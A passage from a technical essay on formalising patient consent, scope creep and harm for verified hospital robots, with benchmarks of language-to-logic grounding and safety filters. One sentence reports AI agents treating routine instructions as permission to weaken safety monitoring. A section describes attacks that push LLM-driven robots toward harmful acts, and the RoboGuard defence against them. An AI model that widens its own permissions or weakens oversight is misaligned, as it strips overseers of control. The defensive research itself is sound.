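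The hospital may be able to use more than one account of consent. Dougherty discusses two shy people who both want sex but never say so. He regards the sex as non-consensual, but much less wrong than sex against someone's will. He describes one option in which the law defines "mental consent" and "behavioral consent" separately and punishes acting without mental consent more severely than acting without behavioral consent. Keiser (2022) similarly argues in *The Case for Consent Pluralism* that attitudes and behaviour each have their own moral weight, which varies with the context. With a predicate for each, the hospital could correct the robot if it touches a willing patient without asking, and take it off the ward if it touches an unwilling one.

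### Why software uses a record

A robot that lifts a patient often wasn't in the room when she agreed, so it looks up an entry in a database, which is neither an attitude nor an act. Organisations also have a legal reason to keep such entries, since a nod is hard to prove a year later. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires those who control personal data to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

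Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, describes building an unusually careful record of this kind at a consumer technology company. Nobody could alter a version of the terms of service after publication, and the software blocked users who hadn't accepted the latest one. Each acceptance was linked to the exact version accepted and to the same user's previous acceptance. Users spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen. Kadaboina concludes that the records were precise proof that users had accepted the terms, but no proof that they had understood them.

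Much of computing relies on the same practice. Singh traces it to the doctrine of "notice and choice", which came from the privacy scholar Alan Westin in 1967. Under this doctrine, an organisation respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. Singh objects that people accept whatever terms they get, because the terms are complicated and people can't negotiate them. A reviewer on Jotwell, a legal scholarship website, adds that nobody could read all the contracts they encounter.

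On the ward, attitude, act and record can come apart in several ways:

| What happened | Attitude | Act | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient gladly agrees to a lift, and the nurse forgets to enter it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clerk ticks the box for the wrong patient | Unknown | No | Yes |
| A patient signs the admission form without reading the line about the robot | None | Yes | Yes |
| A patient agrees, then changes her mind and tells a porter, who doesn't pass it on | No longer | Withdrawn | Yes |

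A robot that relies on the record would touch the patients in the last three rows, and a proof about the record would not reveal any problem.

Kadaboina's remedy, designed for software agents that accept each other's terms, is to record every later action as well. Before acting, an agent logs the clause it checked, its decision and its reasoning. The hospital robot could log which permission it relied on for each touch. A nurse could then use the log to find permissions the robot had misread, but not permissions that someone had entered incorrectly.

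### What a permission has to contain

The dictionary's Consent(x, a, t) names a patient, an action and a time. A patient who says "you can lift me, but not by my left arm, and only today" has given more information than these arguments can hold. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, represents a permission by six parts, C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩:

- H is the person who consents.
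- A is the set of action types they permit.
- S is where the actions may happen, which can mean rooms or parts of the body.
- T is the period from the start of the permission to its end.
- E is the set of exclusions, meaning actions the person has explicitly ruled out.
- P is 1 if the permission may be passed on and 0 if not. It is 0 unless someone sets it otherwise.

For the patient with the bad arm, A contains lifting, S contains her back and right arm, T contains today, and E contains any lift by the left arm.

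The tuple has no part for the recipient. In Haklidir's definitions a person grants consent to a particular robot, and one of the examples depends on a second robot being outside the set that a factory worker agreed to. A program that read only the six parts couldn't make that distinction. The hospital therefore adds a seventh, R, for the robots to which the patient gave the permission. A permission c then covers an action if every part matches:

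Covers(c, r, a, b, t) := a is in A, b is in S, t is in T, no exclusion in E applies, and r is in R or, if P is 1, received the task through a chain that began with a robot in R

Here b is the part of the body that the robot touches. Touch must also take b as an argument, but the world model already records the location of each contact because the force limits depend on it.

The default of P = 0 guards against the permission gradually widening. In another of Haklidir's examples, a resident tells a home robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot assigns the kitchen to a second and tells it to arrange with a third to throw out expired items. Each robot's reading of its instructions may be reasonable, but most people wouldn't expect tidying to include throwing their things away. This also happens in practice. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents took routine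 instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Haklidir measures such widening as the share of what the last robot believes it may do that lies outside the original permission:

ScopeCreep(n) = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| ÷ |Cₙ|

Cₙ is the set of combinations of action, place and time that the robot considers permitted at step n, and S₀ is the set that the person originally permitted. If the robot considers 50 combinations permitted and 49 are in S₀, the score is 0.02. Even a score this low can matter, because the remaining combination may be lifting the patient by her left arm. If a rule contains "never", any score above zero is a problem.

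### Withdrawal

A permission also has to be live, meaning that the patient gave it and hasn't withdrawn it since. The world model predicts the next state from the present state and action, so it can use the past only if the present state carries some trace of it. One yes-or-no variable for each permission is enough:

Live(c, t) = ¬Withdraw(c, t) ∧ ( Agree(c, t) ∨ Live(c, t − 1) )

A permission is live at a given step if the patient gives it at that step or it was live one step earlier, unless the patient is withdrawing it at that step. If the patient gives and withdraws permission in the same step, the withdrawal takes precedence. The verifier needs only the variable that records whether a permission is live, but a nurse who wants to check an entry needs the full log.

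Finding an acceptance in a log doesn't show that consent still holds. Kadaboina used a model checker to verify that an agent never uses another's service unless their chain of records contains at least one full or conditional acceptance. Nobody can delete entries from the chain, so an old acceptance would satisfy this property even after a later refusal. The system therefore also has to track the current position, which Kadaboina does with seven states, including Accepted, Conditional, Rejected and Stale. An acceptance can be set to lapse when the other side changes its policy. Similarly, the hospital could let patients' consent lapse when it fits the robot with a new gripper, since they agreed to the old one.

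Haklidir's framework doesn't yet model withdrawal, and getting a stop signal through a chain of robots in real time is still an open engineering problem. Even with one robot, a patient may say "stop" when she is half a metre above the bed. Her permission is then no longer live, so the robot immediately breaks the rule by still touching her, but letting go would drop her. Any patient may change her mind during a lift, so a verifier would find a possible breach for every robot that lifts people.

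The rule needs a clause for actions already under way when the patient withdraws consent. The robot must not start any new touch, and must set her down and release her as soon as it safely can, within ten seconds (an invented figure). The verifier can check this, provided the robot never starts a lift it couldn't end in time.

### A score for old or vague permissions

A permission may be live and still make a careful nurse ask again. Haklidir proposes a score from 0 to 1 for this:

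Γ = α × irreversibility + β × elapsed time + γ × length of the chain + λ × ambiguity

Each of the four quantities also runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates the delivery of her medicine to a pharmacy robot, which delegates administering it to a bedside robot. Three of the maximum eight hours have passed.

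| Quantity | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility of giving oral medication | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Elapsed time, 3 of 8 hours | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain, 3 of at most 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| Ambiguity of "daily care" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| **Total** | | | **0.495** |

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, and the robot goes ahead.

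These weights are illustrative, and Haklidir says that setting real ones will take empirical work. The result is sensitive to them. If the weights for irreversibility and elapsed time were swapped, the medication score after three hours would be exactly 0.45, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the robot wouldn't have asked. With the original weights and everything else unchanged, the score passes 0.45 after 72 minutes, so the robot wouldn't have asked after an hour.

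A weighted sum can also hide a missing permission. Haklidir's system separately detects that giving medication isn't among the actions the patient permitted, so Covers is false, and no score should make up for that. The score is more useful when a permission does cover the action, because it can help separate certain consent from merely possible consent.

Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible and requires fresh consent for it, whatever the score. Most patients on a ward are vulnerable, so the hospital robot would usually have to ask before touching them. Asking before every touch is a good default, but Haklidir warns that people who get too many requests start approving them automatically. The acts of consent and the records of them would then still be in order, but they would reflect the patients' state of mind less and less.

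### The GDPR's two articles on consent

Article 4(11) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time, requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it, and makes the organisation using their data responsible for showing that they consented.

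Article 4(11) is mostly about the moment of agreement, and Article 7 about what happens afterwards. A hospital that followed only Article 4(11) could obtain consent properly but never let the patient withdraw it. If it followed only Article 7, it could keep good records and let her withdraw her consent, even though someone had forced her to give it.

The law was written for data, and Haklidir points out that it doesn't cover physical actions by robots or consent passed from one robot to another. The law allows organisations to process sensitive data on grounds other than consent, such as a person's vital interests. The hospital's clause on touching has no such alternative, so it forbids the robot to help an unconscious patient off the floor.

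Emergency medicine presumes consent when a patient is unconscious. If the hospital also counted such patients as having agreed, its records would contain agreements that never took place, and other robots might rely on them. Haklidir uses the term consent "fabrication" for this kind of unverified starting point. It would be more honest to add an exception for emergencies to the rule and leave the meaning of Consent unchanged.

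### What cancels consent

The permission's parts take care of "specific", and a clear enough act takes care of "unambiguous". "Freely given" and "informed" are harder, because they depend on why the patient said yes. Singh's list of criteria for valid consent includes freedom from coercion, true and complete beliefs, mental capacity, not being in the other party's power, and not being misled by them. The robot could observe some of these much better than others:

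| What cancels consent | Example on the ward | What the robot could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The patient is still drowsy from an anaesthetic | Drug doses and times in the record, and whether she answers simple questions |
| Coercion | Her son threatens to stop visiting unless she agrees | Little, unless he says it in front of the robot |
| Dependence | She fears that refusing will annoy the nurses | Almost nothing |
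| Deception by the robot | It promises a one-minute lift and plans a ten-minute one | The mismatch between its words and its plan |
| Deception by others | A porter tells her the lift is compulsory | Little, unless it hears him |
| Missing information | Nobody mentions that the lift may hurt | What it told her, and her answer if it asks her to explain the lift back |

The robot's own honesty is the easiest of these to verify because the engineers have access to both its statements and its plan. For coercion and dependence, Haklidir concedes that the framework assumes people gave their original consent freely.

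Dependence may matter more than open threats. The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Roseanna Sommers* summarises experiments in which almost everyone handed over their phone for a search when asked. Far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search was reasonable, and reading participants a statement of their rights first had limited effect. A robot that first tells people they may refuse might therefore get nearly as many people to agree reluctantly as one that doesn't.

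This creates a problem for the split into certain and possible consent. The touching rule requires certain consent, so the robot must rule out anything that might cancel consent. It can never rule out that somebody pressured the patient an hour ago, so CertConsent, taken literally, would be false of everybody and the robot could touch no one. The engineers therefore have to write "nobody has pressured this patient" into the specification as an assumption, and the hospital has to support that assumption by other means, such as having a nurse ask patients in private.

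For capacity, they also have to decide whether a patient must use her ability to think the decision through or merely have it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) put this question to lay people in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*. Each of 364 participants read about someone who agrees to ankle surgery, sex or a police search. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the validity of his consent at 6.0 when he was able to weigh the options and did so, 6.4 when he was able to but didn't bother, and 4.8 when he wasn't able to. In a second experiment with 384 people, about surgery only, the ratings for the same three cases were 6.2, 5.9 and 5.2, even though the patients who didn't bother to weigh the options made the wrong choice for themselves.

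Participants therefore required the ability to think carefully, but didn't require patients to use it. This is convenient for engineers, because staff can assess and record an ability, while nobody can see whether a patient thought carefully. But the ratings for people without the ability were still above the middle of the scale. A hospital that used the word exactly as participants did would accept agreement from patients who couldn't understand the question.

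### Whether a deceived yes counts

Under most legal and philosophical theories, a serious lie cancels consent. Sommers tested whether ordinary people agree, using online surveys of adults in the United States. In nearly two dozen short scenarios, someone states a condition for agreeing, and the other person lies about it to get a yes. Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether the deceived person had consented.

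In one scenario, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her he is single. Participants gave her consent an average rating of 77, although they rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85. The average consent rating was 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied that insurance would pay for an ankle operation. Sommers repeated five scenarios with a nationally representative sample. These covered sex, surgery, a police search, research and a house sale, and most people again saw consent in all five.

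Participants were judging more than whether the person had said yes, since their consent ratings differed between women who had all agreed aloud. Sommers tested this by comparing lies with other ways of getting agreement. A woman who agreed to sex because a man lied about being married scored 76 for consent, while one who agreed because he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret scored 31. In a further experiment, sex with a very drunk woman who had said yes also scored well below sex obtained by the lie.

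The experiment closest to the hospital case gives weaker support. A patient wants a surgeon to fix her bunion during an ankle operation, but only if her insurance will pay. In one version, he admits that it won't and she refuses, but he fixes the bunion anyway while she is under anaesthetic. In the other, he lies that it will and she agrees. The 101 participants rated her consent at 8 when she refused and 42 when he lied, which is still below the middle of the scale. When asked to vote as jurors, 60% said that the surgeon who lied had committed battery, compared with 69% for the one who ignored her refusal, a difference small enough to be chance. People seem to treat deceived agreement to surgery as something between consent and refusal.

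Some lies did cancel consent for most participants. When a man got into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and let her believe he was his brother, her consent scored only 26. Sommers suspected that people care more about whether a lie changes what the act is than about how much it matters to the person deceived. In one scenario from an experiment with 604 people, a volunteer called Brett lets a professor examine him in front of medical students, mainly because he wants them to learn something. Participants recognised that Brett cared more about the learning than about which part of his body was examined. They still saw less consent when the professor promised to examine his abdomen but examined his ears than when the professor lied about whether the students would learn anything.

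The design of the permission parallels this result. The permission specifies the body part, the action and the recipient, but not Brett's purpose. If the professor examines Brett's ears, Covers is false and the robot's verifier would detect this, whereas the other lie leaves every formula unchanged. When engineers choose what a permission contains, they also choose which lies can cancel it. Sommers criticises the lay view for relying on this kind of fixed list of important features, which leaves people unable to decide for themselves what matters.

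Later work has refined the finding but not settled its explanation. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a way to measure what is essential to an act without relying on judgements of consent. One test based on how people describe actions, the "by" test, predicted those judgements, but another, the "basically doing" test, did not. Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, studied what expressions of consent convey to ordinary speakers, with 1,232 participants in all, and found that "I consent" typically suggests that someone else will act on the person consenting, who accepts this for some further end, such as getting well.

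If that is right, the record should include purpose. A patient who agrees to a lift so that she can go for an X-ray probably hasn't agreed to it once the X-ray is cancelled. The hospital can add an eighth part, G, for any purpose or condition that the patient mentions. Recording these would also expose the lie about insurance, provided that the patient had said she cared about the cost. The hospital would still have to decide separately whether to follow lay or legal usage where they differ, but with G in the record it can at least represent both.

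### The robot's entry for consent

The revised entry uses the act as its basic term because the robot can observe it, and treats the record as a copy that may be wrong. All the choices and figures in the entry are invented.

| Predicate | What it names | Designation or definition | Undecided cases and known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree(c, t), Withdraw(c, t) | Events | Designation: the patient says or signals yes to permission c, or takes it back | Sleepy nods. The robot learns what patients tell staff only from the record |
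| Covers(c, r, a, b, t) | Relation | Definition: the action matches all eight parts of c, including any purpose the patient mentioned. T lasts at most 12 hours | "Help me up" doesn't name a part of the body |
| Live(c, t) | Depends on history | Definition: agreed to, and not withdrawn since | Withdrawals that nobody records |
| Cancelled(c, t) | Condition | Designation: the patient couldn't understand the request, or someone pressured her, misled her or left out something she had said mattered | Pressure is mostly invisible to the robot |
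| Consent(x, r, a, b, t) | Depends on history | Definition: x gave some permission c that covers the action, is live and isn't cancelled | Emergencies need an exception in the rule |
| CertConsent(x, r, a, b, t) | Depends on history | Definition: a live permission covers the action, x confirmed it to the robot in the last five minutes, and the record shows no sedative in the last 24 hours | Assumes that nobody has pressured or misled x |
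| PossConsent(x, r, a, b, t) | Depends on history | Definition: x has said or done something, or the record contains something, that a reasonable person could take as agreement, and x hasn't clearly withdrawn it | Too generous for touching; used for duties such as bringing medicine |

A patient who agreed yesterday to being turned in bed, and is now asleep, hasn't confirmed her consent in the last five minutes, so the robot has to wait until she wakes or call a nurse. A five-minute limit would be absurd for catching a fall, so the hospital makes one exception. If a patient says yes on admission, that counts as certain consent to being caught until she goes home or withdraws it.

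## Using machine learning to supply the mapping

People wrote every entry in the hospital's dictionary by hand. The staff will keep giving the robot new instructions in English, and the words of each instruction have to be matched to entries in the dictionary. A language model can do this by choosing from the predicates the engineers have declared, and current models choose well when a suitable predicate exists. For a word like "person", which nobody can turn into a formula, a trained network can instead determine directly whether the predicate holds. Finding out what the network's own predicate refers to is much harder than choosing a declared one.

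### Lifting, translation and grounding

English and colleagues turn a sentence into a usable formula in three steps. Suppose a nurse tells a robot, "Never lift the man in bed four."

1. Lifting finds the phrases that describe conditions in the world and replaces them with placeholders. The sentence becomes "Never prop₁", where prop₁ stands for "lift the man in bed four".
2. Translation turns the lifted sentence into logic: □¬prop₁.
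3. Grounding replaces each placeholder with a predicate and arguments from the signature: □¬Lift(r, patient_4).

If the program picks patient_14 instead, the formula looks just as good, and the verifier can prove that the robot never lifts the man in bed fourteen.

GinSign, English and colleagues' system, grounds a phrase by first picking a predicate and then picking arguments of the types that predicate takes. In their warehouse example, the signature has five predicates: deliver(Item, Location), pickup(Item), search(Item), get_help() and idle(). There are 80 items and two locations. A program that chose a whole expression at once would have 322 options: 160 deliveries, 80 pickups, 80 searches and the two predicates without arguments. GinSign chooses among five predicates, then at most 80 items, then at most two locations. It can't produce deliver(loading_dock, apple), because a loading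 dock isn't an item.

The program writes the candidate names in front of the phrase, and BERT, the small early language model that grouped people with countries, chooses one of them. The same trained network can therefore work with a different list of names. BERT considers at most 20 candidates at a time, so it picks one item from each of four batches of 20, then picks one of those four.

### The comparison on VLTL-Bench

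Most earlier test sets checked only the logical structure of a translation, so *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, which also has a correct grounded formula for every sentence. Its sentences come from 43 templates in three domains: traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. The phrasing can be odd, as in an instruction for the robot to "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage", which means search(wine_glass).

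An older system, Lang2LTL, grounds a phrase by converting it and the candidate names into lists of numbers and finding the most similar name. These are the percentages of sentences that each system translated correctly:

| | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, logical structure only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lang2LTL, grounded formula | 73.6 | 59.0 | 38.8 |
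| GinSign, logical structure only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GinSign, grounded formula | 98.3 | 93.4 | 95.0 |

The two systems did equally well on logical structure alone, but in the warehouse domain Lang2LTL's finished formula was wrong more than half the time. English and colleagues attribute the difficulty of that domain to phrases that look nothing like the names they stand for, such as "long chair" for bench.

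GinSign also beat the general language models it was compared with (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini), though not in every setting. In grounding the arguments, its F1 score in the warehouse was 94.2 out of 100, against 70.3 for GPT-4o, but in search and rescue GPT-4o scored 95.1 and GinSign 91.1. All three general models are now well out of date.

The test is also much easier than the hospital's problem. Each domain has only four to seven predicates, while the hospital's dictionary already has more than a dozen. The test's words, such as "wine glass", are also uncontested, so every phrase has one right answer, which "harm" does not.

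Types can be wrong too. The warehouse signature takes its items from the 80 object classes of the COCO image dataset, which include "person", so pickup(person) and deliver(person, loading_dock) are well-formed expressions. Filtering by type rules out nonsense only if whoever wrote the signature assigned the names to sensible types.

GinSign scored lower on predicates that weren't in its training data. When English and colleagues held some predicates back from training, its F1 score on them was 80.3 for traffic lights, 85.5 for search and rescue and 73.0 for the warehouse. When they held back the whole search and rescue domain, the score there was 50.7. If a hospital writes its own dictionary, none of its predicates will have been in the training data.

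The most important limit for safety comes from how the task is defined. English and colleagues define grounding as a total function, which assigns every placeholder to something in the signature, so the system cannot answer "no predicate fits". Suppose a nurse tells the robot never to embarrass a patient. The dictionary has no predicate for embarrassment, a known gap listed in its entry for harm. A system like GinSign would return the highest-scoring predicate, perhaps Touch, and the verifier would then prove something about touching instead. An engineer listing the model's variables by hand would probably have noticed that one was missing.

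In the benchmark paper, English and colleagues describe another system, ConformalNL2LTL, which refers a phrase to a human when a statistical measure of its confidence falls below a threshold the user has set.

### Results with 2026 models

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested much newer models on commands for a rover in an underground mine. The rover has 36 declared propositions covering places, actions and sensor readings. On 599 commands that a language model had reworded, Claude Opus 5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the correct one 97.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 96.2%. The researchers' own translator, which is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, scored 95.4%. It answers a fixed set of questions about the command, such as whether the rover must avoid a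 place.

Picking the right proposition from a few dozen well-chosen ones is therefore nearly a solved problem. The two large models did worse on instructions for a robot that handles numbered objects at numbered places (91.0% and 88.5%), and worse still on deeply nested sentences about colours (74.0% and 73.3%). The colour sentences use the propositions' own names, so most of the difficulty there is probably in the logic.

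One of the rover's 36 propositions, "person", is true when a person is nearby. A typical rule is □(person → hold), which means that the rover must keep still whenever this proposition is true. The 97.2% figure therefore includes how often the model selects "person" when a command mentions a person. It does not measure whether the sensor would detect a miner lying on the ground, because the test takes the sensor reading as given.

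Schön and colleagues also prove a simple limit. Let E be the event that the intended formula is among those that the translator can produce. Then

P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct, given E) ≤ P(E)

If, hypothetically, a tenth of the nurses' instructions concern things the dictionary has no predicate for, a translator can get at most 90% of the instructions right, however good its language model is. Translating the rest correctly requires adding the missing predicates to the dictionary.

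When the translator recognises nothing in a command, it returns the formula "true", a choice Schön and colleagues call arbitrary. This guarantees that the output is always valid logic, and none of their test commands triggers it. It would be a dangerous default for safety rules, because "never embarrass a patient" would become a rule that every robot obeys whatever it does.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checks that each formula can be satisfied and isn't automatically true, and it tries to repair any formula that fails or else rejects it. The system also receives a description of what each proposition stands for, such as "lane departure detected" for p and "obstacle detection active" for q. Of the formulas it generated, 86% passed the check, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference. The system builds on Flan-T5-XL, a small model by current standards, so a newer one would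 presumably do better than 28%. The gap between the two figures is the more useful result. If a model confuses p with q, it writes a rule about lane departures where the engineers wanted one about obstacles, and that rule still passes the check.

Translators also leave people to connect the symbols to measurements. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), most work in the field treats propositions as ready-made symbols and doesn't deal with measured signals, physical units or numerical thresholds. For example, even if a model always chooses the proposition Touch correctly, an engineer still has to decide that a touch begins at 0.5 newtons.

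### Grounding "do not harm" in a scene

A rule such as "do not harm anyone" names no place or object, so what it forbids depends on who and what is in the room. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to work this out while a robot is running. It protects robots whose plans come from a language model, and it works as follows:

1. The robot keeps a map of the regions it can drive through and the objects in them, such as people and chairs.
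2. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, reads this map together with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
3. It writes temporal-logic formulas about the robot's available actions. If there is a person in region 2, for instance, it might write □¬goto(region_2).
4. A conventional algorithm checks the planned actions against the formulas, and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

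The researchers tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, their strongest prepared attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. An attacker who could see everything inside RoboGuard succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the prepared attack worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

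Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the algorithm in the last step always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas. They note that the robot is safe only if the formulas match what its designer means by safety. The failures in their tests occurred because the language model wrote the wrong formulas or left one out. In some cases it had to recognise that a hammer is a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the success rate of attacks in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the proof still held.

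They used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably overlook fewer hammers. But a better language model doesn't help with errors in the map. In one trial the robot was told to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about people, and the robot was free to explore. RoboGuard wrote the rule once the mapping software had added a person. On a ward, RoboGuard would write no rule for a patient whom the software never detected.

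### Grounding a company's rules in its policy

The AWS tool for checking text against a company's rules does something similar for a chatbot's answers. AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules.

AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* separates two steps. Language models first translate the conversation into values for the policy's variables, and they may make errors. A logic solver then checks those values against the rules, and this check is sound if the translation is right. For example, a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translation sets isFullTime to true and tenureMonths to 18. The solver applies the rule that full-time staff with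 more than 12 months' service are eligible, and confirms the chatbot's answer.

Several language models translate each text independently, and the confidence score is the share of them that agree. The customer sets the threshold for this score. If three out of four models agree, the score is 0.75, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.9. Below the threshold, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and returns up to two competing readings, with situations in which they differ.

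The AWS service can also report that it found no variable for part of the text, which GinSign cannot do. But a customer can easily overlook that report. In an AWS example, a student argues that late homework is allowed because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may mark the argument as valid. It will probably list the fake note among the things it could not translate, but the customer's software has to read that list. Similarly, a policy with a variable for agreement but none for deception could allow a lift for a patient who said yes because she mistook the porter for her son.

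Agreement among models is limited evidence that a mapping is correct, because models that learned from similar text may well share the same misreading, and the score would then be 1. The score is best at catching vague or overlapping variables, because different models interpret them differently. For these cases, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends improving the descriptions and lowering the threshold only as a last resort. The service can also rewrite ambiguous descriptions for a person to review and accept. This review needs care, because a new description can change which cases a rule covers without changing the rule's formula.

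### When the network is the predicate

In all these systems, the model picks from predicates whose meaning somebody else has supplied. For a learned predicate, such as the robot's Person, the network's output determines whether the predicate holds.

A sensible approach is to use the network to judge what holds at each moment and logic to check patterns over time. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses language models as the labelling function, which decides whether each proposition holds, and ordinary software to evaluate the temporal formula. The models labelled individual propositions very effectively. When they had to evaluate temporal patterns themselves, stating the pattern more precisely or adding the formula did not reliably improve their accuracy.

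*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that goes further than RoboGuard by doing without both a map and a list of rules. A vision-language model takes the camera image and writes its own predicates, such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign). It can use only four spatial words (on, near, around and between) but can name any object in the image. A second network finds the pixels that show the sign, and the program widens that patch because the word was "around". The program then uses a depth camera to project the patch onto a grid of the floor, and keeps a count of safe and unsafe observations for each square. If eight out of ten observations were safe, the square scores 0.8, and with a cut-off of 0.9 the robot has to stay out (these figures are invented). Finally, a controller keeps the robot within the permitted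 squares while altering its movement as little as it can.

In experiments, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that couldn't reason about context. Its guarantee is a probability that accounts for the chance that the networks miss an unsafe area, but assumes that when they do detect one, they do so before the robot enters it. To measure how often the networks fail, someone has to say which areas really were unsafe. The guarantee therefore depends on that person's understanding of "unsafe", which doesn't appear in the formulas.

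### Unsafe regions of a latent space

CORE marks squares of floor, which a nurse could inspect. Many learned world models instead compress past images and actions into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how each action will change it. No single number in the list has to correspond to a position or a force.

Engineers can still mark some latent states as unsafe. They collect recordings, label the moments that show a failure, and train a network ℓ that gives failures a negative score and everything else a positive one. That alone isn't enough, because a robot can get into a state in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure has become unavoidable. A latent safety filter therefore computes a second score:

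V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here z is a latent state and f(z, a) is the state that the world model predicts after action a. A state's safety is the lower of its own score and the score of the best future still open to the robot.

Suppose the hospital robot carries a cup of hot tea. Its model has no variable for spilling, but staff can recognise a spill on video. Let ℓ have the invented values 2 when the cup is level, 1 when it is tipping and −1 when the tea has spilled. If every action leads from "tipping" to "spilled", V(tipping) is the lower of 1 and −1, which is −1, so a tipping cup counts as unsafe before any tea spills. From "level", driving slowly keeps the cup level, so V(level) is 2, while driving fast makes it tip. The filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged unless the planner selects driving fast, which the filter replaces with driving slowly.

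The roboticists Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy proposed filters of this type in 2025 and used one to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. The method suits hazards that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, so it is appealing for a word like "harm". It can only express distinctions that the latent state retains.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that a latent state may compress or blur information about hazards. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in information the robot needs to act safely. Consent is a clear case, because it depends on history. A model trained only to predict the next image may not retain which of two patients in identical positions agreed to a lift. If it assigns both patients the same latent state z, any predicate computed from z has the same value for both,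 however many labelled examples the engineers add. They would have to store the agreement outside the latent state, as the dictionary already does with the variable Live.

The world model may also be wrong about places that rarely appear in its training data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training didn't include the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier should mark such a route as uncertified, though the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the idea. Junwon Seo, working with Nakamura and Bajcsy, has extended the latent filter so that it also steers the robot away from states where the model is very uncertain. This would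 help with the forklifts but not with the two patients, because the model may predict both of their images with complete confidence.

### Reasoning shortcuts

To train ℓ, people label the failures themselves. Labelling every concept in a rule is expensive, so engineers sometimes label only the outcome and rely on the rule to give the concepts their meaning. Suppose a network looks at a corridor and outputs two concepts, Person and WetFloor. A fixed rule then decides whether the robot halts:

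Halt ↔ (Person ∨ WetFloor)

Nurses label each image only with whether the robot should have halted, and the engineers train the network until Halt is always right. It could end up like this:

| In the corridor | Network's Person | Network's WetFloor | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| A person | No | Yes | Yes |
| A wet floor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every label is correct and the robot always obeys the rule, but its concepts of "person" and "puddle" are swapped. Nobody notices until the hospital fits better tyres and tells the robot to halt only for people. The robot then halts for puddles and keeps driving when a patient is in its way.

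The machine-learning researcher Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. In their example, a car confuses pedestrians with red lights, which does no harm as long as it has to stop for both. The confusion becomes deadly when an emergency vehicle that is allowed to pass red lights uses the same concepts.

The swap is one of many mappings that get every label right. The network must classify an empty corridor as "neither", because any other output would make the robot halt. It can classify each of the other three situations as "person", "wet floor" or "both", since all of these make the robot halt. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and only one gives the concepts their intended meaning. Training on more images with the same kind of label does not reduce this number.

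Marconato and colleagues have analysed several remedies. In this small example it's possible to count what each would achieve:

| Added requirement | Ways left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | None |
| The concepts must differ between all four situations, so that a second network can tell from them what was in the image | 6 | Training the second network. The swap survives |
| Label both concepts in images of a person alone | 9 | Labelling concepts in some images |
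| Learn a second task that depends on people alone, such as when to say "excuse me" | 4 | A second set of outcome labels |
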